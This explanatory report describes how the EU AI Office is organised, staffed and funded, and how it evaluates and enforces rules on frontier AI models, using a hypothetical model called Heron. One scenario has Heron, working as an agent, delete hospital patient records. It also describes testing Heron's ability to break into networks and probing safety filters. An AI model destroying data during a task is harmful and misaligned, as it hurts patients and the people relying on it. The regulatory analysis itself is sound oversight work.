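# The EU AI Office: organisation and technical staff for overseeing frontier AI models

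## What is the EU AI Office, and what must its staff be able to do?

The European AI Office is the department of the European Commission that supervises the developers of the most capable AI models on the European market. It also promotes the use of AI in European industry and helps national authorities apply the EU's AI rules. More than 125 people work there in six units, one of which deals with AI safety, according to the Commission's public profile of the department, *European AI Office*.

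The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and also enforces them directly against companies in a few fields, the best known being competition. Its civil servants work in directorates-general, which resemble ministries. The AI Office is part of the one for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT).

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. It sorts them by risk. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Act bans a few practices, places heavy requirements on high-risk uses such as border control, requires labels for chatbots and deepfakes, and places no obligations on the remaining systems. A model is the component inside such a system, without the interface. The Act covers models in a separate chapter,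 which only the Commission enforces.

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can perform a wide range of tasks competently, and other developers can build it into many products. The company that puts a model on the EU market is its provider, wherever that company is based. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to businesses that build on it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that these duties already apply to models released since 2 August 2025, while providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

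Some GPAI models fall into a stricter category, GPAI models with systemic risk. The Act, as revised in July 2026, defines a systemic risk as one that comes from capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under *Article 51* (European Commission online edition), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. When enforcement began, the Commission gave examples of the harms: cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological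 or nuclear material (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

### A department of the Commission

The Commission created the Office before the AI Act was law. Negotiators had reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the Commission wanted to start preparing before formal adoption. The European Commission's *Commission Decision establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), dated 24 January 2024 and in force from 21 February, lists the Office's tasks. The first is to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating GPAI models, although no one could compel a provider to submit to testing for another two and a half years. Tasks further down the list include monitoring for unforeseen risks, investigating possible infringements and helping to prepare Commission decisions.

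The same decision makes the Office part of DG CONNECT and subject to that department's annual management plan. Unlike an EU agency such as the European Medicines Agency, the Office has no legal personality or management board of its own. The AI Act also treats the Office as only a "function" of the Commission, and every mention of the Office legally means the Commission. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether the Office has enough powers and resources, and by 2 August 2029 on whether the EU might need a separate agency.

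Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, working through the Office, has been able to request documents and information from GPAI providers, evaluate their models, and require measures up to withdrawing a model from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its officials explain in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that they prefer to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

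### Seven jobs

Providers of models with systemic risk must meet the general duties and also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Office staff have to check that providers meet each of these four additional duties. The Act contains no job descriptions, so the skills below are inferred from its requirements.

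| Job | Where it comes from in the Act | Skill it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a compute estimate | Articles 51 and 52 | Knowledge of how large training runs work |
| Reading a provider's safety report | Articles 53, 55 and 91 | Risk analysis, plus subject knowledge in fields such as biology |
| Judging a provider's own test | Article 55 | Experimental design and statistics |
| Designing and running a dangerous-capability test | Article 92 | Machine-learning engineering, plus knowledge of the threat |
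| Assessing cybersecurity | Article 55 | Security engineering |
| Handling an incident report | Articles 3 and 55 | Technical forensics and fast legal classification |
| Building a case that survives in court | Articles 93, 94 and 101 | Procedure, evidence and litigation |

### One model's way through the Office

If a company in Singapore trains a model and wants to sell access to it in Europe, it must appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Office can contact. The company must also work out whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk category.

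The company thinks it does not. Heron has 150 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

That is just under the threshold. An engineer at the Office can check the figure from the hardware side. The company used 8,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and on average ran at 40% of that speed:

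8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

The missing operations come from a long second stage of training, in which Heron practised tasks and received scores for them. The engineer needs a lawyer to determine whether that stage counts towards the Act's threshold. The threshold applies to the cumulative computation used for training, so on a plain reading the stage counts and Heron exceeds it. A lawyer working alone would probably have had no reason to doubt the first figure.

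Under Article 52, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider above the threshold can still contest the classification and may try to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. To assess that argument, the Office needs people who can measure capabilities.

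If the company accepts the classification and signs the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers can use to show they meet their obligations, it sends the Office a safety report on Heron. A careful reader with no technical training can check whether the report covers every risk on the list, but will find it harder to tell whether the evidence supports the conclusions. If the company rates the biological risk as low because Heron did badly on a quiz about laboratory protocols, a biologist would want to know whether a lack of such knowledge is what holds attackers back. A provider that doesn't sign the Code has to show another adequate means of compliance, and the Office's reader then has no familiar template to work from.

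In the test described in the report's section on cyber offence, Heron failed in all 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network, and the company concluded that it lacks the ability. A statistician would object that zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of almost 14%. An engineer might add that Heron worked through a bare chat window, without the software tools that a real attacker would connect to it. Both objections matter legally because the Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and a lawyer needs help from people who run such tests to say what the state of the art is.

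The Office asks for more detail, first in a dialogue and then through a formal request. It sent its first requests to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, mention the possible fines and specify the information required. The Office needs technical staff to specify that information well. A request for "test results" may bring back only a summary table, whereas someone who has run such tests would ask for the full transcripts, the number of attempts per task and the tools available to the model.

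If the answers are insufficient, the Office may test Heron itself, after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model without asking for information first if it is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, its group of independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission's decision requesting access to specify the technical means, components and conditions. Besides an API, the interface through which outside software sends queries to a model, the Commission can request the source code, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees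 have, and can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The people drafting the decision therefore have to know which of these things their experiment needs and how fast the connection must be.

Then staff have to run the experiment. They build a copy of a company network, cut off from the internet, and give Heron the tools that a competent attacker would use. They run it several hundred times, with its safeguards on and off, and read the logs to make sure that each success is a real break-in and not a flaw in the scoring. Suppose that without its safeguards Heron gets in on 30 of 300 attempts, a 10% success rate. An attacker who made ten independent attempts would then have a 65% chance of getting in at least once. The 10% rate is also consistent with the company's own result, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about one time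 in eight. The company may therefore have been unlucky or careless rather than dishonest.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. It must then examine their information security and their independence, including any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Hiring experts reduces the Office's workload, but its own staff must still define the question and recognise a poor answer.

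The Commission may require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it cannot issue this kind of order without technical work. The provider might offer a fix before it is ordered to act, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with break-ins. The Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter, but someone should first try to get past the filter.

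A thief who copied Heron's weights could run the model without the filter, so the company's security needs checking too. A security engineer would look at which employees can copy the weights, whether anyone would notice, and who can enter the data centre. The law requires an "adequate" level of protection, which means little until somebody decides which attackers a provider should be able to withstand. The Office needs similar security itself, because it will handle trade secrets and perhaps weights.

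Three months after launch, an incident report arrives. Heron, working as an agent for a software firm, has deleted patient records at a regional hospital. Serious incidents under the Act include death, serious harm to a person's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An engineer has to judge whether the disruption is irreversible, which depends on the backups. Engineers and lawyers together have to judge whether Heron "indirectly" led to harm when surgeons postponed operations. They may not have long, because in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures on the basis of an apparent infringement, even before it opens formal proceedings.

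If Heron had done similar damage during an internal trial before launch, the law would be much less clear. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. But it also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that stem from development. In *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), Constantin reported that lawyers are already disputing how far the Act applies to real incidents involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

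Suppose, finally, that the Commission decides to fine Heron's provider over its inadequate testing. It must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even for withholding a document. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such cap. After the preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted versions of the documents in the file, except the Commission's internal papers. They will look for weaknesses in the result of 30 successes out of 300. The Commission's lawyers will have trouble defending that number, however sound the experiment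 was, if the engineers did not record which version of Heron they tested, what instructions they gave it and how they scored each attempt. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so its judges may also examine the 300 attempts.

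## How is the Office organised, and who takes the decisions?

The lawyers and engineers who would build a case against Heron's provider work mainly in two of the Office's six units. The other four fund AI research or help European companies and public services use AI.

The Commission built the Office out of a department it already had. In May 2024 it announced that DG CONNECT's Directorate A would become the AI Office, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024), and the change took effect on 16 June. Kroet, in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, counted five units. A sixth, for health, existed by the Office's first anniversary, when data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* listed it. On the Commission's internal charts the Office is still Directorate A, so its units carry the numbers A1 to A6:

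- A1, Excellence in AI and Robotics, funds research and development. Its programmes include GenAI4EU, which supports new uses of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and in public services.
- A2, Regulation and Compliance, writes the detailed rules under the AI Act and handles the legal side of enforcement.
- A3, AI Safety, assesses systemic risks and evaluates the most capable models.
- A4, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, drafted the Commission's two main plans for promoting AI, the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Demur Gaspard*, a profile of the unit's deputy head, adds that he coordinates the EU's networks of digital innovation hubs and testing facilities for companies.
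- A5, AI for Societal Good, works with international partners on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.
- A6, AI in Health and Life Science, is the newest unit and covers medicine and biology.

Two advisers work alongside the units. One handles international affairs, and the other is the lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist appointed in 2026.

The Office promotes AI as well as overseeing it. It coordinates the AI Continent plan, and the Commission as a whole invests more than €1 billion a year in AI research and innovation, according to data.europa.eu.

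### The people in charge

Lucilla Sioli has headed the Office since it opened. She has been an EU official since 1997 and was previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* still listed her as director in 2026, under Roberto Viola, Director-General of DG CONNECT since 2015. The organisation chart on the European Commission's page *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* dates from 1 July 2026, so it would not show any reshuffle since enforcement began.

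Staffing has changed more below Sioli. The Office opened with two posts empty, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The post of AI safety head then stayed vacant for about 18 months. In December 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that it had gone to Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy.

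The head of A2, Kilian Gross, left at around the same time. He had led the unit since 2024 and was also Sioli's deputy. In November 2025 the Commission chose him to run another part of DG CONNECT, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). He now oversees the DG's work on supercomputers, quantum technology and chips. He and his team drafted the original proposal for the AI Act, according to EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*, so A2 began enforcement without the official responsible for the law's first text.

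Public records show less turnover in the other units. Agence Europe reported in 2024 that Cécile Huet was head of A1 and Martin Bailey was head of A5. The Parliament Magazine's profile of Malgorzata Nikowska, a speaker at a February 2026 event, identifies her as head of A4.

### Lawyers in A2, testers in A3

When the Commission presented the Office in 2024, it assigned A2 to coordinate enforcement across the EU, contribute to investigations and administer sanctions, EUbusiness reported. A3 was to identify the systemic risks of very capable models. According to IAPP's *Kilian Gross*, A2 also prepares guidance and secondary legislation, supports codes of practice and technical standards, and cooperates internationally on regulation.

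On these descriptions, A3 would design the break-in test for Heron, run it, and judge how much danger the result implies. A2 would check that the Commission had a legal basis for demanding access, that the provider got its hearing, and that the finding amounted to a breach of a particular article. The legal question is separate from the technical one because a dangerous model does not always involve a breach, and a provider can break the law by withholding a document even if its model is harmless.

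In practice, the division between A2 and A3 isn't strict. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a July call for contract staff, describes case teams in which technology specialists and lawyers investigate possible infringements together. The call recruits mainly for A2 and A3, but it doesn't reserve engineers for A3 or lawyers for A2. Placement depends on the candidate's strengths and the Office's needs at the time. That seems sensible, because even an information request depends heavily on technical detail.

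The same call includes posts for operations specialists, who would track every contact with a provider and flag missed deadlines or inconsistencies. If Heron's provider gave one training figure in March and another in June, an operations specialist might well be the first to notice. The call also includes posts for paralegals, who would organise the evidence and maintain the case files that the provider's lawyers may later inspect.

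A2 also does a lot of work unrelated to frontier models. When enforcement began, the European Commission explained that the Office enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems. The July 2026 revision of the Act clarified and widened the Office's supervisory role, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

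National governments also need A2's help. In a letter about setting up national authorities and penalties, Viola asked member states to send their penalty rules to A2's mailbox and offered Gross and a colleague as contacts. A2's lawyers have to divide their time between all this work and any frontier-model case. A3's remit is narrower, so its staff are easier to count as capacity for overseeing frontier models.

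### From a test result to a fine

Suppose A3's testers record Heron's 30 successful break-ins out of 300 attempts, and the case team concludes that the provider assessed the risk badly. The team writes up the evidence and proposes a next step. The heads of A2 and A3 review the draft and pass it to Sioli. She can send it back or support it, but the Act gives her no powers of her own.

The file then goes to Viola, who is responsible for all of DG CONNECT, a department with ten directorates and 852 employees in 2025, according to Wikipedia. The Commission's rules of procedure require the department to consult the Legal Service on drafts with legal consequences, and to consult other departments with a legitimate interest. If Heron's provider were American, for instance, the trade department might want to be consulted.

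The political level begins with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy since December 2024. Her cabinet, a small personal staff, reads the file before she does. According to the European Commission, the head of her cabinet, Antti Timonen, manages relations with the cabinets of the Commission's President and executive vice-presidents. An objection from one of those cabinets would therefore probably reach him before any formal vote.

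Virkkunen also answers for the Office in public. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports Virkkunen's reply.

At the top is the college, the 27 commissioners acting together, who decide by majority. Many steps in a case never get that far. The AI Act and its implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, distinguish between steps for the "AI Office" and steps for the "Commission":

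| Step | Body named in the law | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue with a provider | AI Office (Act, Articles 91 to 93) | Talks |
| Request for information | Commission (Act, Article 91) | Written request |
| Evaluation of a model | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board (Act, Article 92) | Testing |
| Access to the model for that evaluation | Commission (regulation, Article 2) | Decision |
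| Measures to reduce a risk or withdraw a model | Commission (Act, Article 93) | Request to the provider |
| Making a provider's commitments binding | Commission (Act, Article 93) | Decision |
| Interim measures in urgent cases | Commission (regulation, Article 5) | Decision |
| Fine | Commission (Act, Article 101) | Decision, after preliminary findings and a hearing |
| Ending fine proceedings without a fine | Commission (regulation, Article 6) | Decision |

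Since the Office is legally part of the Commission, the middle column is less conclusive than it seems. It does suggest that the legislators expected officials to talk to a provider and test its model without going to the commissioners.

The Commission's rules of procedure allow it to take decisions in four ways, not all of which require a vote of all 27 commissioners. The commissioners can vote at a meeting or use a written procedure, in which a draft passes if none of them objects by a deadline. They can also empower a single commissioner to take "management or administrative measures", or delegate such measures to a director-general.

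In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has limited what the college of commissioners can empower a single commissioner to decide. In *AKZO* (1986) it accepted that one commissioner could order an investigation at a company's premises, because an investigative step is a management measure. In *BASF* (1994) it held that the college itself must adopt a decision that finds an infringement and imposes a fine.

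If the same logic applies to AI, Virkkunen could sign a decision demanding access to Heron's weights, and she or a senior official could sign a request for its test logs. A fine would have to go to all 27 commissioners. For the steps in between, such as an interim ban on a model or an order to withdraw it, neither the Act nor the implementing regulation specifies who within the Commission must sign. Taking a widely used model off the European market is hard to describe as routine management, and the provider would surely challenge a decision signed by one commissioner. A decision by the full college would therefore be safer, though slower.

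Imposing a fine also requires going through much of this hierarchy twice, first for the preliminary findings and then for the final decision. In between, the case team reads the provider's reply and may have to rerun a test or drop a charge. The European Commission's *Article 101* provides for informing the AI Board about fines, but the member states on that board cannot veto them.

Dropping the case also requires a formal decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on Heron, the Commission would have to let that company comment first. The implementing regulation that the Commission adopted in July lets it reopen a closed case if the provider supplied misleading information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. A3 would therefore have reason to keep its test of Heron in working order after the case was closed.

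### Inside the Commission

The EU could have given the job to an agency instead of a Commission department. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared the two designs in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* and concluded that a department leaves the Commission with more control over policy and daily enforcement than an agency, which works more independently. They preferred a hybrid of the two.

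The clearest advantage of making the Office a department of the Commission is the power to fine. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, EU case law has restricted the transfer of discretionary powers from the Commission to other bodies. The European Medicines Agency, for example, can investigate a drug company, but the Commission imposes the fine. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, does fine credit-rating agencies itself, under legislation that specifies the breaches and the range of fines in detail. Breaches of the AI Act would be hard to list that precisely because so many of its duties depend on what counts as adequate or state of the art. As part of the Commission, the Office can take a case from the first test to a proposed fine without handing it to another institution.

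The Office sits in DG CONNECT alongside two other directorates that enforce the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content and other risks on online platforms. One of them also works on the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest technology companies. Their officials already know how large companies contest information requests and claim that documents are confidential. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission drew on precedents when it wrote the procedures for AI cases. Agence Europe reported that DG CONNECT has its own cybersecurity unit and support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for technical help with cyber risks.

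This arrangement makes the Office dependent on commissioners. A commissioner with other priorities, such as a trade negotiation, can delay a case that the technical staff consider ready. But commissioners can also give a decision political weight that an agency's director would lack, which may matter when a company's home government objects. Which effect will matter more for AI is uncertain, since much depends on who the commissioners are and what else is on their agenda.

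The Office has no budget of its own for hiring. DG CONNECT expects to offer about 40 contract posts in the Office during 2027, but according to the July call, they depend on negotiations over the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The European Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

EU staff law also fixes the terms of these contracts, and the call is open only to EU citizens. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's difficulty in building its team to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent the member states. Sioli can ask for exceptions or more posts, but she can't simply match a developer's salary offer to an engineer she needs.

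## How many people oversee frontier models, and who pays for them?

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's new powers took effect, 71 people worked in the two units that enforce the AI Act, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That is about half of the AI Office's staff. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the AI safety unit (A3) at 36 people, which would leave 35 in Regulation and Compliance (A2).

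Other published figures range from about 30 to more than 140. Most are compatible because they refer to different dates or different parts of the Office.

### From 60 people to more than 140

The Commission first planned an office of about 100 people, with 80 coming from outside the Commission and 20 from inside, according to minutes of a meeting with national diplomats reported by Kroet (2024) in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. By the end of May 2024, Kroet reported, the planned total was 140, and the Commission still had to recruit about 80 of them. The other 60 or so were already in place because the Office took over an existing directorate.

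Seven months later the Office had about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom worked specifically on the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who followed the negotiations on the Act for his political group, was arguing for a much larger team, so he had no reason to overstate the existing numbers.

The Office had more than 100 staff by mid-2025, according to data.europa.eu, and more than 125 by September, when Transformer reported that the Office wanted another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Agence Europe reported that Commissioner Virkkunen told Parliament in 2026, before August, that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Either recruitment had run late or departures had offset some of it. The Office took up to two years to reach the size the Commission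 had announced in May 2024.

The most recent figure for the safety unit is about 40 people, which the New York Times reported in late September 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 100 | Planned size of the whole Office | Kroet |
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned size, with about 60 in place and 80 to recruit | Kroet |
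| December 2024 | about 85 | Whole Office, about 30 of them working on the AI Act | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | Whole Office | data.europa.eu |
| September 2025 | more than 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | more than 140 | Whole Office, over 40 of them in A3 | Agence Europe |
| July 2026 | 71 | A2 and A3 together | Politis |
| July 2026 | 36 | A3 | Stan |
| September 2026 | about 40 | A3 | Uuk, citing the New York Times |

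In May 2026, the European Commission's public profile of the Office still gave the 2025 staff figure of "more than 125". This was still accurate but out of date, as the Office then had 140 staff.

Voss also complained that the Commission had promised 80 additional people for the AI Act in December 2023 but seemed to be counting staff across the whole Office, including those working on international coordination and AI for societal good. The Office did grow by about 80, from 60 to more than 140. But A2 and A3 had only 71 people in total in July 2026, so those two units would not have gained 80 even if nobody had been working on the Act in December 2023.

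### Three figures for the safety unit

The safety unit's reported size is 36, "about 40" or "over 40", depending on the source. The New York Times figure of "about 40" is consistent with both of the others, since 36 rounds to 40. Virkkunen's and Stan's figures differ by at least five people.

The Commission has not explained the gap, which could be due to timing. Virkkunen answered before August and Stan wrote on 28 July, and a unit with many fixed-term contracts can lose five people in a few months and replace them by September. The two figures could also cover different categories of staff. Besides officials and contract agents, a Commission unit may have agency workers, trainees and national experts, whose governments lend them to the Commission for a few years. A commissioner asked about capacity might well count all of them, while a personnel list might leave some out. A fair working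 estimate is roughly 40, with 36 as the cautious figure.

Virkkunen added that most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That means at least 21 of the 41, and possibly many more. The work on Heron called for biologists, statisticians and machine-learning engineers as well as security specialists.

A2 works on frontier models only part of the time, and the Commission does not publish what share. The Office would have the equivalent of about 54 people working on them if A2 spent half its time on them, and 71 if it spent all of it.

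### What the AI omnibus added

The July 2026 revision of the AI Act, known as the AI omnibus, expanded the Office's work by putting a large group of AI systems under its supervision. The press mostly covered the revision's postponement of rules. The Commission proposed the revision in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

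For example, the Office supervises a tool for screening job applicants if Heron's provider sells it, but a Danish authority supervises a similar tool that a Danish start-up builds on Heron. The Office also supervises the AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, which include some of the world's most widely used AI products. Uuk notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine.

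National authorities still supervise AI systems used by border control authorities and financial institutions, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The Commission's proposal also left AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, with the authorities for those sectors.

The Office acts as a market surveillance authority for the AI systems it oversees, the kind of body that checks whether toys or electrical goods on sale are safe. The Commission expected this work to include reviewing technical documentation and training data, sometimes requesting source code, handling complaints and serious incidents, and imposing penalties. It also proposed that the Office assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale and, from 2028, run an EU-level "sandbox", where companies can try out a system under supervision before launch.

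The same omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk systems in regulated products until August 2028, Politis reported. But chatbots must already tell people they are talking to a machine, and since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A2 has had to take on the ban with the staff it had in the summer and anyone who has joined since.

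### The 53 posts

MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Office planned to hire 53 additional people for these duties. The Commission did estimate that the work would take 53 full-time staff, but it intended to hire only 38 of them. The remaining 15 were to come from people already in post:

- five contract agents with legal and procedural skills
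- five officials
- three contract agents to set up and run the sandbox
- two people with IT and administrative backgrounds to manage case-handling software.

The 38 newcomers would all be external staff, mainly contract agents, with a few national experts. The omnibus therefore created no new permanent posts.

On paper, none of the 53 would work on frontier models. The Commission justified the posts entirely by the increase in the number of AI systems to supervise, and it described existing staff levels as sufficient for the supervision the Office was already responsible for. That included frontier models, so the Commission was in effect saying in late 2025 that the frontier-model team was big enough. It also said that the Office's staff were already fully occupied with implementing the Act, so moving 15 of them to new duties could leave fewer people for model cases, particularly if the five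 with legal skills come from A2.

The separation is unlikely to be complete in practice. Anyone who tests a chatbot for dangerous behaviour learns something about the model inside it, and the Commission expected the two kinds of evaluation to support each other. Staff who arrive in early 2027 would also have several months before the high-risk rules apply, and Sioli could assign them to model cases for some of that time. If half of the 38 worked on frontier models, they would add 19 people to a unit of about 40. But management would have to choose to do this, since the Commission asked for the money for something else.

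### Have the 38 arrived?

Two days before enforcement began, the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the Office "with an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies" (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). Fortune ran the same story under a headline about a new team of 38 bureaucrats (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). A reader could easily conclude that 38 inspectors had just started work in Brussels.

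The 38 people in the wire story had almost certainly not started work in July. Their number exactly matches the Commission's estimate for the omnibus (53 minus 15) and is close to the 40 or so contract posts planned for A2 and A3 in 2027. Those posts still depend on next year's budget, so nobody can have filled one by July. The wire story gives no source for its figure, so the match could be a coincidence, but the simplest explanation is that the 38 people and the 40 posts are the same positions at two stages of planning.

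If the Commission fills all the posts and nobody leaves, A2 and A3 will have about 111 people by the end of 2027. This total is the 71 plus the 40, without adding the 38.

The posts are also late. The Commission's estimate included six months' pay for the new external staff in 2026, on the assumption that they would start around the middle of that year.

### Who pays

The EU budget pays for the Office, largely through the Digital Europe Programme, which funds areas such as supercomputing, cybersecurity and AI. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's 2024 decision creating the Office, officials come from DG CONNECT's existing staff, the programme's administrative budget pays the contract agents and other external staff, and the programme's AI budget covers the Office's operating costs.

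The Commission told national diplomats in early 2024 that it did not expect extra funding for the Office in the EU's 2021–2027 budget, according to Kroet. Countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden wanted to know how the Commission would redistribute existing money, and asked for reassurance that the Office would have enough staff. Their concern was reasonable, because under this arrangement each additional enforcer costs money that could have gone to AI projects in Europe.

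Transformer cites a starting budget of €46.5 million for the Office, a figure from the think tank Center for Future Generations, but does not say what period it covers. The Commission later estimated annual pay at about €101,000 for an external staff member (€4.858 million for 48 people) and about €188,000 for an official. At the lower rate, the Office's original 80 recruits would cost around €8 million a year. The €46.5 million therefore either covers several years or includes a lot besides salaries, so it is a poor guide to the Office's annual spending.

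The Office relies on contract agents partly because they are cheaper, but also because their posts are easier to create. The annual EU budget includes an establishment plan, a table that fixes how many posts for officials and temporary staff each institution may have. Parliament and the member states approve the plan, and the Commission then divides its posts among its departments, so an additional official for the Office usually means one fewer elsewhere. Contract agents are not in the table, so DG CONNECT can hire them if there is money in the right budget line. Their posts are also easier to lose when that money runs out.

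Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines pay the Commission an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income towards the cost of supervising them. The AI Act has no such fee for providers of frontier models. The omnibus proposal included charges for assessing high-risk systems before sale, but the Commission did not count on fees to pay for any of the 53 posts.

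### The 2027 budget and after

The Commission expected the omnibus duties to cost €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. The 2027 figure consists of €6.3 million for external staff and related administrative costs, just under €1 million for the five officials, and €500,000 for operations. The Commission had already set aside the €500,000 for the Office in the Digital Europe work programme.

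The €6.3 million was not new money either. The Commission planned to ask, in the 2027 budget procedure, to move it from the programme's AI budget to its administrative budget. It justified the transfer by arguing that the omnibus would speed up the development and deployment of AI in Europe, one of the programme's aims. That is an awkward reason to hire supervisors, who may one day have to take a product off the market. But the transfer would allow the hiring without a request for extra money.

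The annual budget procedure also affects when new staff can start. The Commission normally presents a draft budget in early summer, and Parliament and the member states negotiate in the autumn and must agree by the end of the year. If they don't, the EU starts January on monthly instalments of the previous year's budget, which makes it harder to offer new contracts.

The Digital Europe Programme ends in 2027, and the staff it pays for will then need another source of funding. In July 2025, the Commission proposed merging the programme into a much larger European Competitiveness Fund in the 2028–2034 budget, with more than €50 billion for digital policy. The proposal allocates money to broad policy areas, so the Office's share will depend on later work programmes and annual budgets. The Commission estimated that the omnibus duties would cost about €8.2 million a year after 2027. Over seven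 years, that is about €57 million, or roughly 0.1% of the proposed digital funding.

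## What does the AI safety unit do, and what has it done since August 2026?

Much of the work of the AI safety unit (A3) starts with reading the long documents that signatories of the Code of Practice send the Office about how they manage risk. The unit's engineers and subject experts are best placed to judge these documents.

### Frameworks and model reports

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it must write a framework, a company-wide document that describes which risks it looks for, how much risk it will accept and what it does when a model approaches that limit. The provider sends the Office the full text within five business days of adopting it. For each new model, the provider also writes a model report that gives the test results and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

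A3 sees more than the public does, since companies may publish only summaries of these documents. But a provider can normally wait until the day of release to send the model report, so Europeans may already be using the model by the time A3 finds any serious flaw in the testing.

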